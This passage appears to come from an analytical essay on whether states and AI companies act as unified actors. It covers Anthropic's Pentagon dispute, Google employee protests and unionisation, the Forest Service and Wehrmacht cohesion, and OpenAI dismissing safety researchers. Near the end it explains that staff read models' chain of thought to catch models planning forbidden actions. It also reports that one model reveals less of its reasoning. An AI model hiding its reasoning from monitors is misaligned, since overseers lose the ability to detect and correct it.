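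On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor. Former security officials, including former CIA director Leon Panetta, and a group of Catholic theologians supported Anthropic, according to *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (Foretek, 2026). A think tank aligned with Trump sided with the Pentagon. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reported that the government urged the court on 18 November to refuse. Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.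 The court had not announced a decision.

Both sides in this dispute were largely united. Trump and Hegseth took the same position, and the department began removing Claude from its work. Anthropic kept to its two limits although it lost military business as a result. Its refusal came from the chief executive himself, whereas at Google some employees objected to their own company's Pentagon contract. Two federal courts, however, ruled in opposite ways on Anthropic's two designations within two months. Departments can also treat the company differently, since the September ruling leaves the rest of the federal government free to use Claude.

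The case also shows a limit on a state's power over its contractors. The Pentagon could stop using Anthropic's model, but the designation did not make Anthropic supply one on the Pentagon's terms. A department can accept that if it has several suppliers to choose from, but it would be in a weaker position if one company were far ahead of the others.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the federal government's work on AI. Five days earlier he had ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in official documents, as far as the law allowed. That order is easy to enforce because anyone can check an agency's website, but coordinating the agencies' work is much harder.

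Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the force. Its vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, head of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology official; and Scott Kupor, head of the government's personnel office. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the members also include Vice President JD Vance and Hegseth. David Sacks, who coordinated AI policy for Trump, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, take part from outside the government.

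The force has 120 days to report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, which gives it until 1 February 2027 if counted from the announcement. Its subjects include dangers to banks, energy, transport, farming, water and the emergency services, as well as biological threats, civil liberties and standards for advanced models. It must also consider the harm too much regulation could do. According to press reports of its charter, it will examine whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about security breaches, hacking and attempts to get round their safeguards.

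This list shows how many agencies already have a part in AI policy. The Pentagon buys models and can ban a supplier. The Federal Trade Commission protects consumers, the Justice Department prosecutes crimes, and the Department of Homeland Security helps protect infrastructure. The Commerce Department controls exports of advanced chips, though none of the force's four leaders comes from it. These agencies have different goals for the same companies. According to Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*, Trump announced the force as a follow-up to an accord with the leading technology companies. NDTV Profit lists Anthropic among the companies that signed the accord, four days after the appeals court upheld the Pentagon's ban.

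The force reportedly exists to coordinate and recommend, which gives it little obvious power to settle disputes between departments. STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026) reports that it will consider how to respond better to incidents under existing legal powers. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that it had no lasting strategy with authority from Congress. Still, Krasner's point about presidential attention applies here, because the force reports to the president, who can give the departments orders if he chooses to spend time on it. If an agency changed its conduct after the report in a way it had previously resisted, that would be a better sign of unity than the report itself.

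### How far Beijing directs Chinese AI companies

Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg found similarly scattered authority in China, which people often treat as a contrast because one party controls the government, the courts and the army. According to their study of energy projects, *Policy Making in China* (1988), top leaders could set a broad direction, but officials below them had to bargain over nearly every large project. A ministry and a province had the same rank, so neither could give the other a binding order. A dam needed the cooperation of many such bodies, and any of them could delay it. This account became known as fragmented authoritarianism.

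Lieberthal and Oksenberg described China in the 1980s, when its leaders were giving ministries and provinces more control over money. Xi Jinping has since moved power back towards party bodies that he and his closest colleagues lead. In 2023 the party created a Central Science and Technology Commission to direct policy across the ministries. Fragmentation may still affect AI, but Xi is a much more forceful leader than those of the 1980s.

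Some bargaining clearly continued. In April 2023, China's internet regulator published draft rules for generative AI that would have made companies guarantee the accuracy of their training data. Scholars, companies and other parts of the government objected. Seven agencies issued the final version in July, which required companies only to take effective measures to improve their data and exempted systems they did not offer to the public. Local governments also competed to build data centres, and in 2025 Chinese media reported that many stood largely idle. That July, Xi asked whether every province needed to develop AI, computing power and electric cars, which suggests that the provinces were not carrying out a single plan.

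On other matters the companies obeyed quickly. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had told firms including Alibaba and ByteDance to stop testing and ordering a chip that Nvidia had made for the Chinese market. Some had planned to buy tens of thousands but then told their suppliers to stop work. If the newspaper's unnamed sources were right, this is good evidence of government control, because the companies had wanted the chips.

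DeepSeek, which a Chinese hedge fund set up with its own money, had a different experience the same year. According to the Financial Times, officials encouraged it to train its next model on chips from the Chinese company Huawei. Huawei sent engineers to help, but the training runs failed. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips for training and used Huawei's to run the finished model. It apparently did what officials asked as far as it could, so the failure is better evidence of the chips' limits than of how willing the company was to comply.

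The Chinese government can forbid a purchase more reliably than it can get a model built to its specifications. It also chooses when to intervene. DeepSeek became important to the state only after it had succeeded, and its founder then met Xi in February 2025. Forecasters would overestimate the state if they assumed it had planned DeepSeek's rise, but they would be more wrong to assume that DeepSeek could now refuse a direct order from Xi.

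### Whether an emergency would unite them

Those who expect governments to act as one over AI can reply that ordinary politics is a poor guide, because in an emergency rivals stop bargaining and legislators give the executive what it asks for. The United States ended production of civilian cars about two months after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941. In September 2001, Congress authorised the use of force three days after the terrorist attacks on New York and Washington, with one vote against. During the Covid pandemic, the US health and defence departments jointly ran a programme that helped companies get vaccines authorised within seven months of its launch. China locked down Wuhan, a city of about 11 million people, at a few hours' notice.

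These cases suggest that a frightened government could override both a company and its own departments, but in other emergencies governments did not act as one. In September 2008 the House of Representatives rejected a bank rescue plan that the president and the leaders of both parties supported, and passed a revised version only after share prices collapsed. During the Korean War, Truman ordered his officials to seize the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court made him give them back. In Wuhan, local officials held back information about the virus for weeks before the lockdown.

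An attack may also unite people without uniting the organisations that have to work together. Investigators blamed poor sharing of information for the failure to prevent the attacks of 2001, but Congress did not put the American intelligence agencies under a single director, the post Clayton now holds, until December 2004.

An emergency can also narrow what leaders consider. Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton argued in 1981 that organisations under threat tend to centralise decisions, take in less information and fall back on familiar routines. These tendencies would help an organisation carry out an order that everyone has rehearsed, but they would help much less with an unfamiliar danger from AI, where leaders may need to hear from a researcher several levels down.

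Governments united fastest in emergencies where the response was fairly obvious. In an AI emergency it may not be, because leaders can agree on the danger and still draw opposite conclusions from it, just as the directors disagreed about what their safety policy required. Clayton, whose force has to report on the risks of AI, told The Wall Street Journal that "The risk of not being first is high." If an American model showed a frightening new ability, an official who shares that view could want to work faster, while a colleague reading the same test results wants to stop.

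## How employees resist, leave and organise

Even when leaders agree on a direction, their employees may oppose it. Staff rarely have a formal right to change a decision, so they usually have to make keeping it worse for the leaders than reversing it. OpenAI's staff managed this in 2023, when nearly all of them threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Sam Altman, but most protests in AI companies have achieved much less.

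Suppose a contract is worth 50 to a company's leaders, and 200 employees threaten to leave if the company signs it. Replacing each of them would cost 1. If the leaders expect only a tenth of them to leave, they expect to lose 20, so they sign. If a competitor then offers all 200 a job and the leaders expect half to accept, the expected loss rises to 100, and the leaders do better to reject the contract. The job offers make the employees' threat more believable, even though the employees dislike the contract no more than before. A single researcher whose departure would cost 60 could also stop the contract if the leaders believed she would leave.

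### Exit and voice

Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) began with the puzzle of why competition from lorries had not improved Nigeria's badly run state railway. The customers who minded bad service most, and would have complained loudest, were the first to switch to lorries, and the state covered the railway's losses. A company can lose its critics in the same way. If the employees who worry most about safety leave first, the leaders hear fewer complaints and may think the problem has gone away.

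Exit and voice can also strengthen each other, because leaders have more reason to listen to someone who could leave. Hirschman thought that loyalty, an attachment that makes members slow to leave, gives them time to try voice first. Loyalty can also keep them too long. He discussed American officials who doubted the Vietnam War but stayed in President Johnson's government. James Thomson, who had worked there, described how their colleagues came to treat them as tolerated critics. Their objections were predictable, and the others could feel they had heard both sides.

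AI researchers can quit more easily than most employees because competitors want to hire them. But a researcher who objects to a practice common to the whole industry achieves little by moving to a competitor. Leaders also learn little from a resignation if the person gives no reason, as when Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos without telling his colleagues why.

### Why protests grow or stop

Few employees would protest alone. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), by the sociologist Mark Granovetter, models this by giving each person a threshold, which is the number of others who must have joined before that person will.

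Suppose ten employees will each join a protest once a certain number of colleagues have joined, and these thresholds run from 0 to 9. The employee with threshold 0 protests alone, the one with threshold 1 then joins, and so on until all ten are protesting. If the employee with threshold 1 instead waits for two others, the average threshold rises only from 4.5 to 4.6, but nobody joins the first protester. An executive who saw the lone protester could easily conclude, wrongly, that the other nine were content.

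Resignations and punishments can have equally large effects on the same ten people.

| Change to the original group | Number who join |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| The employee with threshold 1 moves to 2 | 1 |
| Everyone's threshold rises by one, for example after a dismissal | 0 |
| The employee with threshold 5 resigns | 5 |
| The employee with threshold 0 resigns quietly | 0 |
| The employee with threshold 0 resigns publicly, and the others count this as a protest | All 9 who remain |

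The model explains why organisers of open letters publish a running count, since each new signature may be enough to persuade somebody else to sign. Organisers can also collect names privately and publish them only when they have enough. In the case where the protest stopped at one person, all ten employees would sign a letter that took effect only with ten names, because each would have nine companions.

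Leaders benefit when employees cannot see what their colleagues think, and they can keep it that way without lying. For example, a manager who invites each critic to a private meeting may sincerely want to listen, but the critics do not find out how many of them there are.

Thresholds are hard to measure, however, and after a protest one can always find a set of them that fits it. People also care who has signed, not just how many, so one respected executive's signature may influence them more than those of fifty strangers.

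### Project Maven

Google is the best case for comparing protests, because its staff objected to military work twice in eight years, with opposite results. In 2017 the company began helping the Pentagon with Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage. Many employees learned of this only in early 2018. About 4,000 signed a petition against it and several resigned, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. That June, Google said it would not renew the contract when it expired the following year. It also published AI principles, promising not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms.

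Bloomberg reported in 2018 that a much smaller group, nine influential engineers in Google's cloud division, had also refused to do a particular job. They declined to build a security feature called an air gap, which Google needed to compete for sensitive military contracts. One of Bloomberg's sources said that a senior executive then postponed the feature. Google could have given the job to others, but the engineers' standing in the company made overruling them awkward.

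Google gave up fairly little by granting the petitioners what they asked for. Reports at the time put the Maven contract at $9 million or a little more, less than a ten-thousandth of the parent company's revenue that year, though some at Google hoped it would lead to much larger ones. Google finished the contracted work, and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote that it would go on working with the military in other areas. Maven continued without Google. Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* notes that the system has reportedly helped to choose targets in the Iran war.

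### From a pledge to a classified contract

Google's leaders became less accommodating. In 2021 Google and Amazon signed Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to supply the Israeli government and military with cloud computing and AI. The National's *Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military* (2026) reports that Google dismissed 28 employees who took part in protests against the contract in 2024. On 4 February 2025 Google removed the bans on weapons and surveillance from its AI principles. Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, the laboratory that builds Google's Gemini models, was one of two executives who announced the change.

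A year later, Google was negotiating a Pentagon contract while the Pentagon was threatening Anthropic for refusing to allow "all lawful uses" of its model. More than 600 Google employees signed a letter asking Pichai to reject all classified work, and IBTimes UK reports that about 20 directors and vice presidents signed openly. Google signed the contract anyway, and the press reported the deal in late April 2026. Under the contract, the Pentagon should not use Google's AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But Engadget's *Google’s Pentagon AI deal reportedly drove the DeepMind team to unionize* reports that the contract gives Google no right to control or veto what the Pentagon does. A Google spokeswoman said that the company was proud to support national security along with other leading AI companies.

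About one in twenty of the company's employees signed the 2018 petition, compared with about one in three hundred for the 2026 letter. The difference in support was smaller than these figures suggest, because the petition stayed open for weeks and the letter circulated shortly before the deal.

### Alex Turner's campaign

Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, tried for months to stop the deal and then resigned. His account, *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026), describes in unusual detail how an employee without authority tries to change a decision. It gives only his side, and he warns that readers cannot check his descriptions of private conversations, which he does not quote.

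He first ruled out the usual methods. Google had already ignored a large petition about its work for immigration agencies, and he thought its executives had learned to withstand sit-ins and strikes. He guessed that Pichai would not mind losing 100 ordinary engineers but would mind losing a few who were very hard to replace. He settled on one such person, Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a leader of the Gemini project. In 2018 Dean, like Hassabis, had signed a public pledge not to support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons.

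Turner also wanted colleagues who disliked the deal to know that they were not alone. In late February he posted a message in a DeepMind discussion channel urging the company to stand with Anthropic, and over 125 people reacted to it with a heart. A heart is a very low-risk way to speak up, and a nervous employee can easily explain it away. Turner noted who had reacted and approached them privately about a petition asking Dean to do everything he could to stop a deal that lacked firm limits. He had about 250 signatures within a day or two. In terms of Granovetter's model, he had found a first step that people with high thresholds were willing to take.

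In March 2026, Dean broke publicly with Google's silence by joining other AI professionals in signing a brief that supported Anthropic in court. Turner quotes a New York Times report that Pentagon officials hesitated to rely on Google because it had dropped Project Maven, a military contract, in 2018 after staff protests, and that the brief had reminded them of this. They doubted that Google's leaders could commit the company to a decision its staff might later overturn.

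Turner then spent his holidays writing a 25-page proposal for contract terms and a review body. The body would only advise, but all the AI staff would learn from a yearly report if the leaders overruled it. He had lunch with Dean, who did not take up the idea of leading it. He sent the proposal to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff assess it. They passed him on to their subordinates, who liked the proposal but told him to expect no answer for months. He was still waiting when Google signed the deal. He learned of it from a group chat, and says Google never announced it internally.

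Throughout March, senior managers had assured him that the leadership shared his concerns and would not sign. Employees who expect their leaders to do the right thing have little reason to organise, so the assurance would have weakened the opposition even if the managers believed it.

Turner believes that Dean could have stopped the Pentagon deal by threatening to resign, and he infers from the weak terms that Dean made no such threat. The inference is shaky, because leaders sometimes refuse to give in to threats and Dean may have argued in private. Dean did leave Google in August, with three colleagues, to found a start-up. Pichai had met them several times to try to keep them, which suggests that Turner was right about how much the company wanted Dean to stay. Nolan (2026) reports in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* that Hassabis gave up the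 title of chief executive on the same day to become chairman. Nothing public links Dean's departure to the Pentagon deal. A threat to leave changes a decision only when the leaders know what would make the employee stay, and Google lost Dean without having to choose between him and the contract.

Hassabis has defended staying inside Google. He once tried to give DeepMind a more independent legal structure, but Google refused. He later told a biographer that he had come to prefer building trust with Google's leaders, so that he would be part of the discussion when a safety question arose. Turner objects that this did not produce a single binding limit in the Pentagon contract. Hirschman's example of the Vietnam doubters supports Turner, but nobody outside the company can tell what the terms would have been without Hassabis. In February 2026 Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon competition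 to develop voice-controlled drone swarms. Google's official reason was a lack of resources, but Bloomberg saw records showing that the decision followed an internal ethics review.

### A resignation and a union

Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at DeepMind in London, resigned in October over Google's military contracts. She had used sick leave and holiday to stop working for a time, starting the day after Google announced the Pentagon deal. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she sent colleagues a letter urging them to "stay human". She objected to what her employer was already doing, whereas many other researchers who left AI companies around that time feared what AI might do in future.

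Liguori also published her employment contract, which forbade researchers to express negative opinions about DeepMind for the rest of their lives. She says in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026), an article sympathetic to the staff, that she found no other leading AI company with so strict a clause. Such a clause keeps resignations quiet, and in the example of the ten employees, a quiet resignation means that none of the other nine protest. Steinhorn reports that DeepMind is now looking to amend existing contracts. The change would not affect the Pentagon, but people would learn more from future resignations.

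Before she resigned, Liguori helped colleagues in London organise a union. The drive began in February 2025, when Google dropped its pledge on weapons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Ask UK Arbitration Body to Trigger Union Ballot* (2026), which summarises a WIRED article. The staff want Google to end the American and Israeli militaries' use of its AI, restore the pledge, set up an independent ethics body and give each employee the right to refuse work on moral grounds. One employee told The National that the company had ignored petitions with hundreds of names and that staff might hold a "research strike", in which they would stop improving Gemini.

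In the spring of 2026, Communication Workers Union members at DeepMind voted on whether to ask Google to recognise their union and another, Unite, and 98 per cent of those who voted were in favour. DeepMind's staff as a whole did not vote (Fortune, 2026). On 20 May Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but agreed to talks through a public conciliation service (Reuters, *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body*, 2026). The union said afterwards that managers had treated the talks as a box-ticking exercise, while Google said it had acted in good faith.

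On 12 November the two unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the British body that can require an employer to recognise a union. A change in the law that April had made recognition easier to win. Unions previously needed a majority of the votes cast and the support of at least 40 per cent of the workers concerned. They now need only the majority, according to a government notice, *New changes due to the Employment Rights Act 2025* (2026). Estimates of the number of eligible staff range from 1,000 to 1,200. If there are 1,200, the old rules would have required at least 480 votes in favour. Under the new rules, 301 votes are enough if 601 people vote.

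By 1 December the ballot had not taken place. When it does, it should be better evidence of what the staff think than any of the letters, because employees vote in secret and do not have to wait for one another. The result could disappoint the organisers, since a few people who are willing to act before most others do can make a workforce look more rebellious than it is. In November, British staff of the games company Rockstar rejected a union by 1,163 votes to 381, according to Engadget's *Workers at GTA 6 studio Rockstar Games vote overwhelmingly against union recognition*. More than 93 per cent of them voted.

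Even if the unions win recognition, the DeepMind staff may not get what they want. When Google declined to recognise the unions, it described their request as one to bargain over "pay, hours and holiday" (Alliance News, *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*, 2026). It now argues that staff may not bargain over which contracts they work on. British law largely supports this. If the committee orders an employer to recognise a union, the employer has to negotiate only over those three subjects unless it agrees to more. A union would still give employees a permanent way to find out how many colleagues share their objections, with less risk of dismissal than if they organised alone.

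### Why Google gave way once

Mint attributes the staff's weaker position in 2026 to cost-cutting, investment in AI and layoffs across the industry. This may be true of Google as a whole, but it fits DeepMind poorly. Steinhorn reports that DeepMind has not laid anyone off in years and worries about losing researchers, who are hard to replace.

A better explanation is that Google had more to lose by giving way in 2026 than in 2018. In 2018 it had to give up one small contract and the hope of others. In 2026 the Pentagon had just labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk for refusing similar terms, so Pichai could expect a refusal to endanger Google's other government business. OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon were also willing to supply the Pentagon. Turner thinks a refusal by Google would have encouraged others to resist. But an executive deciding alone could reasonably fear that Google would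 be treated as Anthropic had been and that the Pentagon would still get its AI from other companies.

The leaders had also changed their minds before the second protest began. They had no settled policy on military AI at the time of the Maven petition, but by 2026 they had spent a year defending a new one. The 2026 protest failed even though staff acted earlier, before the company had signed anything.

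Secrecy probably made the second protest harder too. In 2018, staff could object to a specific use, the analysis of drone footage. Under a classified contract, Google's employees and executives may never learn what the military does with Gemini.

Two protests are too few to separate these causes, but they suggest that how strongly staff feel is a poor guide to the outcome unless one also knows what the leaders would have to give up. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms because its chief executive did, so the companies' different choices reflect their leaders' views at least as much as pressure from staff.

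### When leaders endorse the letter

Employees sometimes sign letters that their leaders support. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter of July 2026 about the speed of frontier AI development, so an employee of either company who signed it was not simply dissenting. Endorsement removes most of the risk of signing, so signatures on such a letter are weak evidence that employees would defy their leaders.

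Employees' signatures on public calls for slower AI development may be evidence that staff would follow a pause. A company's promise to pause depends on every team keeping to it, and a researcher who has publicly supported a slower pace would find it more embarrassing to resume work in secret. If the company's leaders had also endorsed a slower pace and later changed their minds, the researcher could remind them of what they said. But supporting a slower pace for the whole industry is much easier than giving up one's own project, and a signature does not show who would be willing to give theirs up.

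### Ten people in a careless company

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argued in 2025 that even a very small group of employees might make a difference. He imagined a company in a hurry, whose leaders talk about the dangers of AI but do not take them very seriously, though ten employees do. Many start-ups let staff pursue their own ideas as long as they cause no trouble, so the ten could take some precautions without convincing the leaders. They would have to make it easier for the company to leave them alone than to fire them. They could also gather evidence of danger that might persuade others.

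Critics replied that he greatly overrated the group's influence. Almost any useful change makes a colleague's work harder, and that colleague will want a good reason for it. A company that dislikes the group's evidence can stop the group from publishing it. The ten would also struggle even to find out what was going on in any fast-moving organisation of over a thousand people.

The two sides also disagreed about how much computing power the group would get. In a company with 1,000 researchers, the ten would be 1 per cent. Shlegeris thought they might get 3 per cent of the computing power, because some of their requests would be obviously reasonable. One critic estimated 0.3 per cent, because the leaders would consider other uses more valuable. The experience of OpenAI's Superalignment team supports the critic, since the team was larger than Shlegeris's group and still could not get the chips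 it had been promised.

Turner's campaign attempted something harder than Shlegeris had in mind, because it tried to stop something the leaders wanted. It had hundreds of supporters but did not get one binding term. Shlegeris's ten would attempt only what the leaders did not much mind, and the events at Google don't show that this is impossible. The nine engineers of 2018 show that a small group can sometimes do more, at least when the company wants something from those particular people. One defender of Shlegeris's argument conceded that some of the ten would need unusual political skill, and a critic agreed that a well-chosen ten might achieve something that ten typical safety researchers would not.

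The group of ten would also have to last. If each member has a 20 per cent chance of leaving in any year, about five will remain after three years. Shlegeris usually advises people against leaving a company that has very few safety staff, though his advice depends on their skills. In his experience, most of those who leave do so because they find the work unpleasant or expect to do better research elsewhere, and many never criticise the company in public. Others pointed to about half a dozen people who did criticise OpenAI as they left. Departures with public criticism are a greater threat to a careless company than quiet ones, but both leave fewer people inside to object the next time.

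Public evidence of employee resistance over-represents failed attempts. People who lose a dispute and resign often have a reason to write about it, but an employee who quietly persuades a manager to run an extra test does not.

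## How leaders keep an organisation together

Employees who defy their leaders make the news far more often than those who obey them. Some of the best evidence about obedient employees comes from the United States Forest Service in the 1950s. In *The Forest Ranger*, Kaufman (1960) asked why its rangers so seldom went their own way, even though they had unusually good opportunities to do so.

### Rangers far from headquarters

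The Service had about 800 rangers. Each ran a district of public forest with a small staff, often far from any superior, and fought fires, sold timber, licensed grazing and looked after campers. Herbert Kaufman, a political scientist, studied five of them in different parts of the country. He first described the pressures that might have divided the Service. Instructions from Washington could arrive late or garbled, and a ranger and his crew developed habits of their own. The ranger lived among the ranchers and loggers he regulated, and might come to care more about their wishes than about the Service's. He also had his own preferences, perhaps for wildlife over timber, and an official belief in decentralisation encouraged him to use his judgement.

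The leaders therefore made many of the rangers' decisions in advance. A manual set out what rangers were allowed, required or forbidden to do. Rangers needed a superior's approval for some decisions, and budgets and work plans set how much time and money each task would get.

The leaders also checked whether rangers kept to all this. Rangers sent in reports and kept official diaries. Inspectors visited, and members of the public could appeal against a ranger's decision, which brought it to his superiors' attention. These checks could be effective together even if each was fairly weak. For example, if each of four other records has an independent 30 per cent chance of contradicting a false diary entry, at least one will contradict it 76 per cent of the time.

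The Service regularly moved rangers to new districts. According to Talking About Organizations' *Administrative Behavior in Public Sector*, a summary of the book, this kept them from "going native". It also let a ranger's successor read his files and see what he had left undone. A ranger who moved repeatedly was likely to feel more at home in the Service than in any one town.

Kaufman thought rangers needed both the will and the ability to do what their leaders wanted. The Forest Service recruited foresters who suited the life, trained them further and encouraged them to identify with it. By the time a ranger ran a district, he usually wanted to do what the manual required, so he could conform and still feel free. Kaufman called this voluntary conformity.

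Fleischman (2017), in *Questioning Kaufman*, questions how much the Service's methods explain. He compares the Service that Kaufman saw with the same agency today and with India's forest departments. All have similar structures, but the two later cases have poorer results. Fleischman attributes the difference to politics outside the agency, including how far the public agrees on its goals and the level of corruption. If he is right, an AI company that copied the Forest Service could not count on the same results, because investors, customers and politicians want different things from it. It would also struggle to write the manual, since its researchers do work that nobody has done before.

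Kaufman replied in *Let's Look Again* that he had not ignored politics. In 1960 he had warned of "the hazards of managerial success", meaning that such a unified service might adapt badly when conditions changed. He thought events had confirmed this, as the environmental, civil rights and women's movements all challenged the Service's ways. A ranger who has internalised the manual needs little supervision, but he may keep following it after his leaders have replaced it.

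### Why German soldiers fought on

In *Cohesion and Disintegration in the Wehrmacht in World War II*, Shils and Janowitz (1948) asked why German soldiers, who risked far more by obeying than the rangers did, went on fighting when they had plainly lost the war. Drawing largely on interrogations of prisoners, they concluded that most soldiers fought for their primary group, the few dozen men they lived with, who gave them comradeship and esteem. A soldier was more likely to desert or surrender once he had lost touch with this group. Shils and Janowitz thought that Nazi convictions mattered little for most of the men, but they acknowledged a "hard-core minority of fervent Nazis" and found that most soldiers believed in Hitler's good intentions until late in the war.

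In *Hitler's Army* (1991), the historian Omer Bartov objected that primary groups could not explain why the German army held together, because losses in the Soviet Union destroyed them within months. Fritz (1996), in *We are Trying... to Change the Face of the World*, quotes a corporal whose company had only 20 men left in late October 1941. If friendship had held the army together, it should have fallen apart that winter, but it fought for three more years.

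According to Baker's summary, Bartov's *Hitler's Army* attributes the German army's cohesion in the Second World War to a combination of Nazi ideology, savage discipline and a licence to brutalise civilians. Bartov estimates that the army executed between 13,000 and 15,000 of its own men, compared with 48 in the First World War.

The two accounts rely on different evidence. Bartov studied the eastern front and made much use of soldiers' letters, while the earlier study drew on prisoners, many of whom had fought in the west. Soldiers can also form new groups quickly, and Christoph Rass, who later studied a single infantry division, found that many wounded men went back to their old units. Soldiers' letters are also hard to interpret, because a soldier who praised Hitler may have meant it, as Fritz thinks many did, but one who despised him risked the death penalty by writing so.

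For leaders, the most important difference between these explanations is whom a soldier is loyal to. Ideology and fear tie him to his commanders, whereas friendship ties him to his fellow soldiers, who may decide not to obey. OpenAI's staff, for example, stuck together very well in opposing their own board in November 2023.

### What AI companies use

Like the Forest Service, AI companies start to build unity through hiring. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about AI that could do AI research. The seven who worked at frontier companies all took the possibility seriously and said they regularly discussed it at work. One said that leaders raised worries about it themselves and encouraged staff to think about them. Academics were much more sceptical, and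 one said that anyone raising such ideas risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Participants generally said that their colleagues shared their views.

Some interviewees pointed out that "deep believers" tend to leave universities for AI companies. Suppose that a fifth of qualified researchers are believers, and that they are three times as likely as the others to take a job at one of these companies. Believers will then make up about 43 per cent of the companies' hires. If 10 per cent of the believers and 20 per cent of the others leave each year, believers will make up about 55 per cent of those who remain after four years, even if nobody changes their mind.

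The interviews are suggestive but limited. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and some were recommended by earlier participants. If only 65 per cent of staff held a view, everyone in a random sample of seven would still share it about 5 per cent of the time. The researchers had a broadly similar outlook, but they disagreed about when AI would automate research and whether governments should set firm limits. Twenty of the 25 called such automation one of the most severe and urgent risks of AI, yet OpenAI had made it a priority. Staff who all expect a technology to arrive may still want either to build it or to stop it.

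Share awards give employees a reason to stay and to avoid dismissal. Suppose an employee would gain 10 by breaking a rule and lose 100 if the company caught and dismissed her. The company has to catch more than one breach in ten to deter her. If she would also forfeit shares worth 900, the threshold falls to one in a hundred. Shares can therefore replace a good deal of supervision.

Leaders can also use shares to discourage departing employees from criticising the company. In May 2024 Vox reported that employees leaving OpenAI stood to lose shares they had already earned unless they signed an agreement never to criticise it. Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares under the clause, apologised for it and dropped it. Shares do not persuade everyone to stay. According to NDTV, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 before his shares had vested,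 warning that AI could kill everyone.

Companies also compartmentalise their work, as Groves did. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that OpenAI staff who had worked on its first reasoning model had to check that a colleague belonged to the project before discussing it in a shared office. Such rules protect secrets, but they also make it harder for critics in different teams to compare what they know. Monitoring messages, downloads and computing jobs helps leaders find out who has broken the rules.

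Reorganising a team attracts less attention than dismissing people, and nobody has to lose a job. Leaders can give the team a new head, divide its work among other teams or move it away from its allies, as OpenAI did several times with its safety staff. Outsiders often cannot tell whether such a change was meant to weaken the team or make its work more useful.

### What a state can add

A government has more power over people who do secret work than a company has over its employees, because it can end their careers by withdrawing their security clearances. Anyone who loses a clearance loses access to every secret project, not just the one they worked on. Since 1988, American courts have largely refused to second-guess such decisions. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission withdrew Oppenheimer's clearance one day before it was due to expire, on charges that included his opposition to the hydrogen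 bomb. His charisma had helped to hold Los Alamos together, but it did not protect him, and the government lost his advice. It annulled the decision in 2022, long after his death.

A state can also prosecute people for conduct that a company could only dismiss or sue them for. American law, for example, makes it a crime to disclose nuclear weapons data. A company can call on prosecutors when somebody steals its trade secrets, as with Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer charged in 2024 with stealing AI designs. But it cannot have an engineer imprisoned for refusing an order, as an army can by court-martialling a soldier. A state can also forbid people to take what they know to a competitor, or draft them into the work, as happened to many of the soldiers at Los Alamos.

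These powers have drawbacks for a state-directed AI project. Security clearances take months to obtain, and requiring them would exclude many of the foreign researchers on whom American AI companies rely. Punishment may also come too late. Klaus Fuchs went to prison for spying in 1950, after the Soviet Union had tested its first atomic bomb.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, during its inquiry into the Hugging Face attack. Balesni had also worked on OpenAI's investigation, and Wang was a programme manager on the safety team, according to Forlini (2026) in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members*.

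All three had argued that companies should preserve their ability to read their models' chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. Safety staff read this text to catch models planning something they should not do. On 1 September The Information reported that Astra, OpenAI's newest model, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking.

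The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that OpenAI, while investigating a leak, suspected three researchers of passing secrets about its models' designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. Security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and saw that some had set their Signal messages to him to disappear. A week later, OpenAI called all three to separate meetings at 2 p.m. and dismissed them.

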